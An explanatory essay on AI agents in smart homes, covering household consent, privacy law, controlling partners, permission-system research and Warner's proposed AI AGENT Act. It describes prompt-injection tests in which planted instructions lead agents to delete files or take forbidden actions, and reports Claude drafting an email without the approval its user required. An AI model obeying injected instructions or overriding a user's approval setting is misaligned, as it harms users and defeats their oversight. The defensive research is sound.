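If pressure matters most, a clearer notice on the front door would help less than it seems to, because each of these people risks something different by refusing. A partner who objects to the hallway camera may face an argument every evening. A tenant could lose a flat, and a nanny could lose her job. Chiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which domestic workers disliked cameras but often couldn't negotiate about them, and guests kept quiet out of politeness.

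One participant was less sympathetic, writing that a plumber can't expect privacy in other people's homes and should find another line of work if being recorded bothers him. That view is easier to accept for a plumber who visits for an hour than for a carer who lives in the house.

Missing consent lowered ratings most in the stories about what the researchers call co-residents, by about 0.7 points more than in the others. The largest fall, 1.5 points, was in a story about a newly married man who had set up a motion sensor in the living room, where his wife worked from home. The only other "co-resident" story concerned a next-door neighbour's security camera, so this result is less general than it looks. Participants had rated the bedside camera so low to begin with that its score had little room to drop, so its small fall of 0.2 points doesn't mean that consent is unimportant there.

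Several participants thought motion sensors were harmless compared with cameras. They have less reason to think so if an agent can read device histories, because it could use the couple's sensor to estimate how many hours the wife spent in the room where she works.

Asked who should obtain consent, 78 percent of participants called the device's owner "very responsible", usually because the owner had decided to buy the device or where to put it. Only 3 percent said the same of the incidental user. Participants split almost evenly on manufacturers, with 102 calling them very responsible and 115 not responsible at all. Some held both the owner and the manufacturer very responsible, which is sensible because the account holder knows who lives in and visits her home, while Google knows more about what a connected agent can reach. None of the setup steps Constantin lists involves asking anyone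 else in the home, or even reminding the account holder to do so.

### How the law treats the rest of the household

If Home MCP came to Europe, much of what the account holder does with it would fall outside the GDPR, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts what a private person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Few families would want to lose this household exemption. Without it, a mother who asked an agent when her son got home would need a legal basis for the question, and he could formally demand a copy of the answer.

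However, the exemption protects only her. According to Recital 18 of the regulation, it doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for household activities, so Google and the company behind the agent would still need a legal basis for handling her partner's and son's data. Her partner and son would have rights against those companies, but might find those rights awkward to use. The footage is stored under her account, and if her son asked a company to delete a clip, it might have no good way to confirm that he is the boy in it.

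It also has limits for the account holder herself. After repeated attacks on his family home, a Czech man, František Ryneš, put up a camera that also filmed the public path and the entrance of the house opposite. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was not a purely household activity, even though protecting one's family can be a legitimate reason to film. Many doorbell cameras have a similar view. An account holder who let an agent compile a daily report from one could have data protection duties toward her neighbours that she doesn't have toward her own son.

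Recital 18 also requires that the activity have no professional or commercial connection. A landlord who monitors a flat he rents out can hardly meet that condition. The nanny's case is less clear, because looking after the baby is a household matter for the parents but a job for her.

American law is more scattered, with no general federal privacy statute. Federal wiretapping law usually permits recording a conversation if one participant agrees, although some states require everyone's agreement. A mother can therefore often record her own conversations with the nanny, but a device that picks up the nanny's private call to her sister is legally riskier because neither participant has agreed. Illinois goes further for biometric data and, as Chiang and colleagues explain, requires companies to inform people in writing and get their written consent before collecting a biometric identifier,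 which can include a face scan. A visitor who has just rung the doorbell is unlikely to have given written consent.

### Controlling partners

Some people are at risk from the account holder. Chiang and colleagues cite reports of abusers who used smart-home devices to make the home unpleasant for the people living with them. In 2018, the New York Times described women whose air conditioning switched itself off, whose door code changed every day, or whose doorbell rang when nobody was there. Interviews like these show that such abuse happens, but not how common it is.

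An agent could make this kind of control much easier. Instead of searching through hours of video, a jealous husband could ask for a daily list of when his wife went out, when she returned and who was with her. Checks on whether the request is authorized wouldn't stop him, because he gave the authorization. The block on unlocking doors would still leave him able to do a good deal of harm by watching her, changing the lights and heating, and sending messages through the speakers.

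Shared control gives a partner some protection. In Google's existing system for outside apps, a home can have several managers, and any of them can see in the Home app which apps have access and remove them. If connections through Home MCP appear in the same list, a wife who is also a manager could discover her husband's agent and disconnect it. Someone who isn't a manager couldn't do this, and a woman who fears her husband's reaction may not dare to.

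Google warns that if a person disconnects an app through her general Google account page, other household members who connected the same app keep their access, and she has to remove theirs in the Home app. A woman who disconnected an app this way the day her husband moved out could reasonably believe that she had shut him out, but if he had connected it too, he could still use it to monitor the house.

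Outsiders can also misuse access that an account holder granted for good reasons.

### When one person can decide for everyone

An obvious objection is that households have always let one member decide for the others. One person signs the internet contract, hires the babysitter or sets the boiler without asking the rest of the family for informed consent. Requiring it would be absurd for most household decisions, and it is unclear why a new thermostat should need a more formal process because it comes with an agent.

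Letting the account holder decide for the household seems right for the thermostat. If she sets it too low, she is cold too. Everyone notices, anyone can complain, and she can fix it within the hour. People can sensibly leave that kind of decision to whoever cares enough to make it.

Monitoring is different because the person who decides on it may not bear the burden. The account holder reads the report on the hallway camera, while her partner and son mostly appear in it. They may never learn that the report exists, so the fact that they haven't complained is weak evidence that they don't mind. Giving the partner the same access would make the arrangement fairer between the adults but would not help the son.

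Parents have a stronger claim than other account holders to decide for others in the home, because the law gives them authority over their children and expects them to use it for the children's benefit. This justifies considerable supervision of a six-year-old and steadily less as the child gets older. A nanny, a tenant or a weekend guest hasn't given the account holder authority to make such decisions, so this argument doesn't cover them, although an employer may still have a separate justification for a camera near a baby.

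The US Supreme Court has dealt with a similar disagreement between people who share a home. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), it accepted that one occupant can let the police search shared rooms while another is away. But in *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a wife invited the police in while her husband stood there and refused, and the Court held that the search was unreasonable as to him. It reasoned that an ordinary visitor wouldn't feel free to enter if one resident invited them in and another told them to stay out.

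These rulings restrict the police, not Google, but they suggest a workable rule for agents. An account holder could connect shared devices on everyone's behalf until another resident objects, and residents could object only to devices that observe them. But people can object only to what they know about. Mr Randolph could see the officers at his door, while someone walking past a hallway camera can't see that an agent has started reading its feed.

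## Permission systems that rely less on the click

Keeping track of what an agent may do, and objecting in time, is a lot of work for the people in a home. Researchers have proposed many ways for software to do more of it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

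The products tended either to keep asking the user to approve the agent's actions or to have a language model review those actions in ways the user could barely see or control.

| Agent | What the user could do | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve each action that needed permission | Approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Give it a task in a remote browser | Set permissions for that browser, where it opened Gmail freely |
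| Claude chatbot | Choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Stop it from sometimes approving its own actions under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Grant access to a folder | Withdraw that access from an old session |
| Codex | Turn automatic review on or off | Turn it on for some tools only |

With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and afterwards explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The inference may well have been right, and a draft harms nobody, but a user who picks "Needs approval" has clearly chosen to be asked, and nothing on the screen shows her that the software sometimes infers permission instead.

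Many of the research proposals did better at sparing users work or at enforcing rules with ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. However, only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which a home system needs to allow. A home system also needs to account for a malicious user among the people who share it, and only one proposal considered this.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) counted the mechanisms in 21 systems already in use in April 2026.

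| Mechanism | Systems with it |
|---|---|
| Boundaries the user sets, such as permitted folders | 16 |
| Approval prompts while the agent works | 15 |
| Rules the user writes | 14 |
| Labels for how far to trust a piece of data | 0 |
| Automatic checks against the user's original request | 0 |

Wang and colleagues take the top three rows as evidence that companies have learned from experience to rely on people. That may be true, but companies may also like prompts because they are easy to build and leave the user responsible for the result. The last zero may also depend on a strict definition, because Claude's inference from the user's request looks much like such a check.

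Common permission mechanisms have known weaknesses. Each time people press "always allow", they give the agent more permissions, and nothing later removes them. Written rules often work only if the language model follows them, and a malicious message can cause the model to stop following them.

### Rules that people write in advance

Written rules could still replace many prompts if the software enforced them reliably. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the agent's assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One of the seven, for example, was reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

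One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the actions that a language model passed to them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group that set its own rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that decided everything case by case. The rule-setting group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still got prompts for most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The rules did reduce the number of prompts, though, from 18 to about 11.

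Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they themselves had earlier said the agent should never take.

No real money or messages were involved, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at home. They probably also welcomed some of the overreach. All 31 rule-writers who were asked whether the agent could phone the airport to confirm the flight said yes, although nobody had requested the call. But 17 of 23 also let the agent read private messages, which is harder to explain that way.

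Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose "never" for private information, although it would have blocked every overreaching action and no necessary one. They could not have known that in advance. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busy, even though it looks like the careful answer.

### Grants that end with the task

A task-limited grant settles more in advance by tying permission to one job. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe a system of this kind called IntentCap. In outline, it works like this:

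1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. A language model drafts a short-lived permission covering what the task needs.
3. Ordinary code checks the draft, which may narrow what the user has authorized but never widen it.
4. The agent works within that permission until it expires.

The draft permission draws on the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions and the state of the computer. Each source can fill in only its own parts, which should stop a tool description, for example, from adding something that only the user may decide.

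Hagverdiyev (*Compromise Is Not Consequence*, 2026) tested whether such limits hold when someone tricks the agent. He wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, in which a document or message contained a malicious instruction. For example, an agent asked only to summarize a report might read an instruction to delete it. He recorded the action each of five small language models then attempted, and submitted that same action request under a broad permission and under three versions of a task-limited one.

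Under the broad permission, between 8.9 and 37.8 percent of decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. None did under the task-limited permissions, which also never blocked a request that the task allowed.

The count of zero harmful actions is less impressive than it sounds, because Hagverdiyev defined a harmful action as one outside the task's permissions, which the service refuses. The experiment usefully shows that the refusals worked, but it couldn't detect harm within the permitted task. For example, Muse giving Robb's address to a buyer wouldn't have counted as harmful, because his permission covered it.

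Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions for every task by hand, which no household will do. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, had a small language model predict each task's permissions from its wording. The test used requests from an invented company with 15 kinds of permission. Limiting each employee's agent to what their department might need cut risk-weighted exposure by 27.9 percent compared with granting everything. Adding the prediction for each task cut it by 84.4 percent.

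That figure also counts permissions the software removed by mistake. In the main comparison, 21 percent of tasks lacked a permission they needed, and 23 percent received an unnecessary one. At the first rate, a household that gave its agent five tasks a day would run into about one missing permission a day. The rate could easily be higher, because a household request like "sort out the weekend" is vaguer than most office requests.

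### Rules about who may learn what

Even a narrow task can require information that the agent shouldn't pass on. The theory of contextual integrity looks at whose information it is, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Software can apply a simplified version:

1. When the agent reads something, the software attaches a label, such as "a guest's health".
2. The label stays with the information when the agent copies or summarizes it.
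3. Before anything leaves, ordinary code compares the label with the recipient.
4. The code then sends it, blocks it or asks.

Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would stop the agent from giving them to a fake shop, but it would also block a specialist travel agency that the user trusts. And it would still let the agent give airlines the passport number of someone who never wants to share it. Households therefore need to be able to adjust such rules.

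This design addresses the weakness that Robb's case exposed. A rule about the home address applies whether the agent sends the address by email, through Marketplace or in a delivery form. Such a rule can also protect people who never saw the setup screen, because it depends on whose information is being shared rather than on who owns the account.

However, the labels can spread too far. If the agent writes one paragraph from ten emails and one of them mentions a diagnosis, cautious software has to treat the whole paragraph as health information. The user then has to approve prompts about harmless messages again. Software that drops labels more readily will sometimes let the agent send the diagnosis without asking.

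Wang and colleagues think labels have stayed out of products partly because people don't think about their data in those terms. Broad categories may be easier. *What should AI forget?* (2026) tested a prototype called Fence, which applies a standing rule to categories of sensitive information in an assistant's memory. Twelve of 15 participants found the assistant's memory easier to understand with Fence than with ordinary controls, but Fence didn't significantly reduce mental effort. Participants' confidence also depended on having more than a status message to check that the protection worked. A study of 15 people is only an early sign that the approach could suit a home.

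### Limits that no setting can lift

Google already uses a fixed limit when it prevents outside agents from unlocking doors. *Trident* (2026) builds a system around such limits. A root policy sets the outer limits, and the permissions for each task must stay within them. A user can approve more permissions during the task, but these can't exceed the root policy either.

For example, the root policy might permit one payment to a supplier already on file, but the agent still can't pay anyone until the policy for the current task includes a payment rule. A language model can select that rule from a library of templates and lower the maximum payment if the user names an amount, but it can't write a new rule or raise the maximum. The software fixes the form of the rule before the agent reads the invoice, and the payee's name is added later. A malicious email could therefore change less than if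 the agent wrote its own permissions while working.

Fixed limits hold even when the account holder is tired, hurried or malicious. Of the four designs, they are the most useful against a controlling partner, who can approve any prompt and write any rule.

Prohibitions on risky combinations of permissions also block things people legitimately want. In Noyan's tests, when the task predictor was not working, the prohibitions removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. When the predictor was working, they added no measurable protection.

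A person who can't reach their front door might have a good reason to let an agent open it for a carer. Google's limit rules that out. Dozens of such limits would be hard to justify, but one that prevents a rare and serious harm may be worth the inconvenience.

### Predicting the user's answer

The fourth design is meant to answer permission prompts as the user would. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data involved in a task, participants chose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

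The prediction software combined two methods. A language model used the person's earlier choices, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program looked for people who had made similar choices, much as a film service does to recommend films.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1% | Share of all predictions that matched the person's choice |
| Precision | 92.8% | Share of predicted grants that the person had allowed |
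| False-positive rate | 15.2% | Share of refused requests that the software would have granted |
| Accuracy at high confidence | 94.4% | Covers only 25.9% of decisions |

About 7 in every 100 automatic grants would therefore have gone against the person's choice. People allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so software that approved every request would have been right 69.3 percent of the time. Without a record of a person's earlier choices, the predictor was right only 66.9 percent of the time, although it did refuse some requests. With a record of one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7 percent.

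The test also left out every case where a participant wanted the assistant to ask again next time. On average, participants chose "always" or "never" for about 45 percent of requests. The high-confidence predictions covered a quarter of those, or roughly one in nine of all choices. Software that handled only these would still leave most of the prompts to the user.

Accuracy was lowest for the smart home, at 80.1 percent, mostly because the software refused things people would have allowed. The only smart-home tool in the study controlled lights, so the result is weak evidence about cameras. For payment details, accuracy fell to 59.1 percent.

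### Whether the software learns carelessness

These figures measure how well the software predicts what people choose, and people often choose badly. In Wu and colleagues' study, 97 percent of participants shared at least one piece of data that a task didn't need. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data 78 percent of the time. The researchers had first asked participants about their privacy concerns and warned them that the assistant might make mistakes.

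Suppose a woman would refuse 20 of every 100 requests if she thought about them, but out of habit she approves 15 of those 20. Software that predicted her clicks perfectly would approve 95 requests, including the 15 she didn't really want. Researchers who compared its decisions with her clicks would report 100 percent accuracy. The method that learns from similar people could also apply the habit to a new user who hasn't yet made any careless choices.

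Software that approves requests in the background may also keep people from becoming more careful, because they see fewer mistakes to learn from. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2 to 25.6 percent, and seeing the mistake seems to have made some of them more cautious.

Written preferences might be a better starting point than clicks. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared language models' decisions with 14,682 choices about smartphone permissions, using 307 short statements in which people described their privacy preferences. The models generally reflected people's preferences well. Impatience is less likely to affect a written statement than a click, but Yan's participants approved many actions they had earlier said "never" to, so statements and choices can conflict.

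Software could ask the user when the two conflict, and grant access automatically only when they agree. It could also show her a few of her past decisions each week and give her corrections more weight than clicks she made in a hurry. Both ideas need testing. Whether a correct prediction could legally count as her consent is a separate question.

### Comparing designs with simulated users

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing permission designs on the same tasks. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the permission questions. User input could significantly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design did best in every situation.

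They describe an agent that receives an email asking for details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger pretending to be one, and often only the user can tell. A better language model wouldn't solve this if the answer isn't in the mailbox.

One of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that a rule suited to one case in this evaluation might not fit a later one. For example, a user who sends the reunion details to one cousin might not send them to anyone who claims to be family.

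Simulated users make tests easy to repeat and let researchers see how a design performs when someone has stopped reading prompts, but they can't show how many real people will stop reading, or when. Measuring that requires a study in which people use an agent for weeks with their own accounts.

### Keeping the data at home

An agent with well-designed permissions may still send a family's mail and footage to a company's servers. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals and found only one designed to protect data from the agent's provider.

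In *Privacy in the smart home* (2025), the non-profit Open Home Foundation argues that homes should store and process their own data wherever feasible. It accepts cloud services that offer convenience or security, or do things home devices can't yet do. But it says these services should stay off until the user turns them on, and that she should be able to turn each one off without losing the others.

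Someone has to buy, update and repair the equipment, which must be more powerful than a typical smart speaker. A model small enough for a home computer may also be easier to trick. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the five small models chose a forbidden action in roughly 9 to 50 percent of the attacked cases. He didn't test a large model for comparison, but at those rates a local agent would need strict limits on what it could do.

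A household could also run the permission check at home and leave the harder work to a cloud model. Noyan's predictor was small enough to run on an organization's own computers, with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a language model). It classified permissions about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger cloud model. It also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a provider can update a cloud model without telling anyone. But the cloud model would still receive whatever the local check let through.

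Local processing doesn't protect residents from one another. A husband can watch his wife as easily with footage stored at home as with footage stored in the cloud. The Open Home Foundation says that the data should belong to the people who buy the devices or live in the home, but it gives detailed control over sharing and deletion to the person or household that pays. A resident who didn't pay may therefore have no control.

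### One household from setup to revocation

Suppose the woman who lives with her partner and teenage son sets up an agent that combines these designs. Nobody has tested the combination, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Part | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Permission for one task | Tests with small models and office requests |
| Rules on information flow | Research prototypes, but none in the 21 deployed systems |
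| Fixed limits | Google's ban on unlocking doors; tests on an invented company |
| Predicted answers | A survey about an imaginary assistant |
| Permission check at home | A test on office requests, none in a household |
| Approval by two residents | Only a proposal |

At setup, the agent can adjust only the thermostat. Each resident has a separate login and can see which devices the agent may use. The family then has to decide which actions need approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. In a home, it also matters who else the action affects.

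| Who must approve | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but the agent logs it | Changing the heating by up to two degrees, drafting a reply | Easy to notice and undo |
| One resident | Emailing someone new, spending beyond a task's limit, giving out the gate code | Hard to undo, but residents already do these things alone |
| Two residents | Connecting the agent to the hallway camera, raising the household's spending limit | Affects people who didn't set up the agent |
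| Not available to anyone | Unlocking doors, telling outsiders that the house is empty, letting the agent widen its own permissions | A single mistake could be serious |

Suppose a woman tells her home agent on Friday to arrange dinner for six on Saturday and spend no more than $120. The software drafts a permission to read the guests' replies, see Saturday's calendar and place one order within that amount. A check that runs in the home compares the draft with the household's limits, and doesn't prompt her because she has just asked for all of this. The permission ends on Sunday at noon.

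One guest's email mentions that he has coeliac disease. The software labels this as a guest's health information, so the agent can use it to choose the food but can't send it to the restaurant. The agent orders one gluten-free meal without giving a name or a reason. The order costs $104, so it goes through without a prompt.

Then the courier asks for the gate code, which the permission doesn't cover. The agent asks her whether to share it, naming the delivery company and the order and warning that the code will keep working until someone changes it. If she doesn't answer within five minutes, the agent asks the courier to ring the bell. The agent has no access to the hallway camera, so it messages her partner to find out whether anyone is home.

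Predicted answers play only a small part here. If the software granted ten requests a day and 7 percent were wrong, it would make about five mistakes a week. That may be tolerable for deciding which of her own calendar entries to read, but not for giving out the gate code.

The two-person rule can also fail, because a partner who is afraid of her may approve the hallway camera under pressure, and the log will record both residents as willing. Blocking certain actions no matter who approves them offers better protection in such a home. The son needs a say too, so he gets a notice when his parents connect a device that films him, and he can object. His parents may overrule him for a good reason, but they can't do it without his knowing.

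Connecting the hallway camera takes two people, but either parent can disconnect it alone. This makes it easier to lose a useful feature than to gain one, which seems right for a device that watches people.

Some months later, she decides to stop using the agent, but removing a grant may not end its access. *AC4A* (2026) presents a permission system that has a dashboard and lets users grant access in ordinary language, such as "calendar for July". If two grants overlap, removing one doesn't end access that the other still covers. Her dashboard should show what the agent can still read as well as which grants she has made. A single button should cancel all her grants, including any that are still active in old sessions.

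The log lists what the agent sent while it was connected. She can ask the companies to delete their copies, but the courier may still have the gate code, so she changes it.

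## The AI AGENT Act and duties that do not depend on consent

Little in American law requires a company to build an agent as cautious as the one in that household. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would give agents certain duties to their users regardless of what the users had agreed to. He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July.

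Much of the proposal is about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit agents from other companies. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of a customer who chooses her own agent to manage her Amazon purchases. In return for this access, agents would have duties. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", much as a lawyer or trustee must.

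### Custodial user agents

The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls these programs custodial user agents. A user must have expressly authorized the agent to deal with a large online platform on her behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

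Such an agent would have to:

- keep the user's data reasonably private and secure
- avoid benefiting itself at her expense or causing her reasonably foreseeable harm
- act consistently with her directions and reasonable expectations
- take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take
- use her data only as the service requires, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale
- record its actions in real time and show her the records on request
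- get her express, specific and revocable authorization before passing its authority to another agent.

Companies could not remove these duties by contract or "by any form of user consent". Under the draft, anyone judging a user's reasonable expectations must also ignore terms of service that conflict with the duties.

Under that clause, Matt Robb's dispute with Meta would depend on whether a seller who pressed "Allow Always" could still reasonably expect Muse to check with him before a stranger came to his building. The setting alone wouldn't decide the dispute. The draft gives users a complaint procedure but no right to sue, so Robb would have had to rely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). For enforcement purposes, the draft attributes an agent's violations to the provider only when they form a pattern, so a single incident might not be attributed to Meta.

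A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use a platform's interface, possibly just by attesting that it complied. The FTC, or a certification body it recognized, would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft doesn't clearly bar the provider's agents from the platform during that time. Certified providers would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. A certification body couldn't get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but all of its revenue could still come from the industry.

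The definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for themselves. A hobbyist would therefore have to register with the federal government before her home-built agent could use the interface to shop for her, which seems excessive.

The draft treats each affected user as a separate violation. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation, an offence affecting 10,000 users could in theory cost more than $530 million, though actual penalties are usually far lower.

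Users would grant permission by designating one or more agents. The FTC would write rules so that platforms could verify a designation and users could easily revoke it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or write standards for limited-scope credentials and real-time revocation. These standards could help with access that survives in old sessions. But the draft does not expressly require a platform to cut off an agent after the user revokes consent; it just permits the platform to do so. It also does not expressly require the provider to delete what the agent has already read.

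### From draft to bill

The bill seems to have changed little from the draft. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) has 25 pages, as the draft did, and the draft already contained all the main components of the bill that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes.

The Congressional Record (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor. The bill went to the Senate's Commerce Committee and has not become law. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and someone will have to introduce it again. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) traces the idea of designated agents to a 2019 Warner bill that Congress never adopted.

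The draft doesn't mention thermostats, cameras or any other home device. Whether it covers a household agent depends on what the agent connects to.

| What the agent does | Whether the draft would cover it |
|---|---|
| Shops on Amazon through an interface for agents | Yes |
| Adjusts a thermostat through the app of a maker with five million customers | No, the maker is too small |
| Reads cameras through Google Home | Perhaps, if Google Home has enough customers and counts as an online platform |
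| Runs on a home computer and controls only local devices | No |

Once an agent qualifies because of its shopping, some of the duties could still apply to what it does in the home. The draft protects any "user data" that the agent accesses for the user, defined as data that an online provider has handled and that can be linked to "a specific person", who needn't be the user. If camera footage stored in the cloud meets this definition, the agent couldn't use pictures of the account holder's partner for advertising, even if the account holder agreed.

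Under the draft, however, the agent owes loyalty only to the user. If the user is a jealous husband who asks for a daily report on his wife's movements, the agent must follow his directions and avoid harming him. An agent that does this faithfully could be worse for her than a careless one. The FTC could set special terms for some commercial settings to account for personal safety, but a marriage would not ordinarily count as one.

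Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act on a platform as if they were the user. A company might build its agent this way to avoid the duties, but it would give up the access the bill guarantees.

### Why a signature doesn't end a fiduciary's duties

Even if a client signs a lawyer's engagement letter without reading it, the lawyer must still keep the client's secrets and not bargain against her. The law imposes these duties because the client depends on someone whose work she can't easily judge.

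Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that many online companies are in a similar position. He called them information fiduciaries because they know a great deal about their users, who know little about them, and they invite users' trust. Goodman describes a proposal by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain that would require these companies to keep data secure and act in the interests of the people they serve. Balkin thought a social network's duties should be narrower than a doctor's, because people expect less of it. A household agent seems closer to the doctor or lawyer, since it exercises judgement for one person and deals with others in her name.

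Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog also favour a duty of loyalty. In their view, a company that people trust with their data shouldn't use it, or design its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. This duty would give users some protection from practices they had never heard of, including ones the company introduced after they signed up.

In 2019 Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes its money by profiling people, they argued, serving users faithfully could mean abandoning its business. Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a statute protecting users would take priority.

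His reply addresses the legal conflict but not the financial one. Warner's draft would reduce the financial conflict by banning advertising based on users' data. But the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says agents might still earn money from contextual advertising, and potentially from affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, so long as the user's interests come first. An agent that earns a commission on one of two similar kettles has a reason to pick that one, and a customer would struggle to prove that the commission influenced the choice.

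An auditor could do better by sending many test requests. Suppose an agent picks the commission-paying kettle 55 percent of the time, and the same agent without commissions picks it 50 percent. With about 1,600 test requests to each version, an auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The auditor would need access to the version without commissions, which a regulator could demand but a customer couldn't.

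### Goodman's doubts about the draft

Goodman, who teaches law at Rutgers, welcomes the draft's aim of preventing "double agents", assistants that work for a platform at the user's expense. She doubts that the technology to enforce it exists yet. An agent's records can list its actions, but its explanation for them isn't reliable. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them.

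She also asks how an agent would know its user's interests. Shoppers care about price, quality, status and ethics, which can conflict. If an agent picks an expensive kettle because it wrongly inferred that its user cares about design, the mistake may look much like favouring the seller.

Goodman doesn't think these problems are fatal, because Congress could push companies and researchers to develop better auditing methods. And for many household disputes, including Robb's, a reliable record of what the agent did would be enough, even without its reasons.

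Goodman's concern about the regulator is harder to fix by technical means. The FTC would decide which providers could stay registered, and she thinks the draft may assume the agency is more independent than it now is. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, so a president could put pressure on a provider he disliked by threatening its registration.

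Even a perfectly loyal agent would have drawbacks. Goodman cites Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher's argument that shopping exercises people's ability to weigh conflicting values, and that an agent trained on past purchases may hold people to their old tastes. A duty of loyalty would not prevent these drawbacks, because the agent would be doing what its user asked.

### Settings that the law chooses

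A legislature could regulate a company's default settings without regulating whose interests the company serves. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the children's code, does this for online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including connected toys and devices. Companies have had to conform since September 2021. Privacy settings must be high by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different setting, and location tracking and profiling are generally off by default. Companies also should not nudge children into weakening their settings. Because people tend to keep defaults, as the experiments on defaults found, these rules protect users who never change their settings.

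The code also has a rule that would help the account holder's teenage son. If a service lets a parent monitor a child's online activity or location, it must give the child an obvious sign when the child is being monitored. A similar rule for household agents could require a light on the hallway camera whenever an agent was reading its feed. The light would cost little, and the parents could still check that their son got home.

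People may still turn off a protective default after repeated requests, and it does not protect a partner who agrees under pressure. Regulators would also have to choose presets for products that change every few months, so it would be sensible to limit the presets to a few permissions, such as cameras, payments and messages to strangers.

### Uses that no agreement can permit

A ban applies whether or not people consent. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, to profile people for targeted advertising, even if they agree. Maryland's 2024 privacy law bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent. The advertising clause in Warner's draft would work the same way.

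Bans are most useful when people can't easily refuse consent. A nanny who is afraid of losing her job may agree to anything her employer asks, so a rule that requires her consent protects her very little. If the law prohibited agents from inferring her mood or health from camera footage even with her consent, her employer would gain nothing by pressuring her to agree.

But a ban also denies a use to people who understand it and want it. A woman with a heart condition might want an agent to notice when she looks unwell. Legislators therefore have to define the banned use narrowly, for example by banning health inferences about employees while allowing a resident to request them about herself. Bans work best for uses that hardly any informed person would accept, or that mainly harm someone other than the person agreeing.

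### Who is bound by an agent's deal

Suppose an agent told to sell a $300 bicycle accepts an offer of $30. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

A court might decide that by borrowing from the law on human agents. An agent who exceeds his instructions can still bind the person he acts for if that person gave the other side reason to believe the agent had authority. The buyer sees a message from the seller's own account and can't know what limits the seller set. The seller could therefore lose the bicycle, unless the price was so low that the buyer should have realized something was wrong.

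The uniform act lets people avoid being bound by some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, but it doesn't clearly help a person whose own agent made the mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a discounted fare, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning could make an account holder responsible for what her agent tells a buyer.

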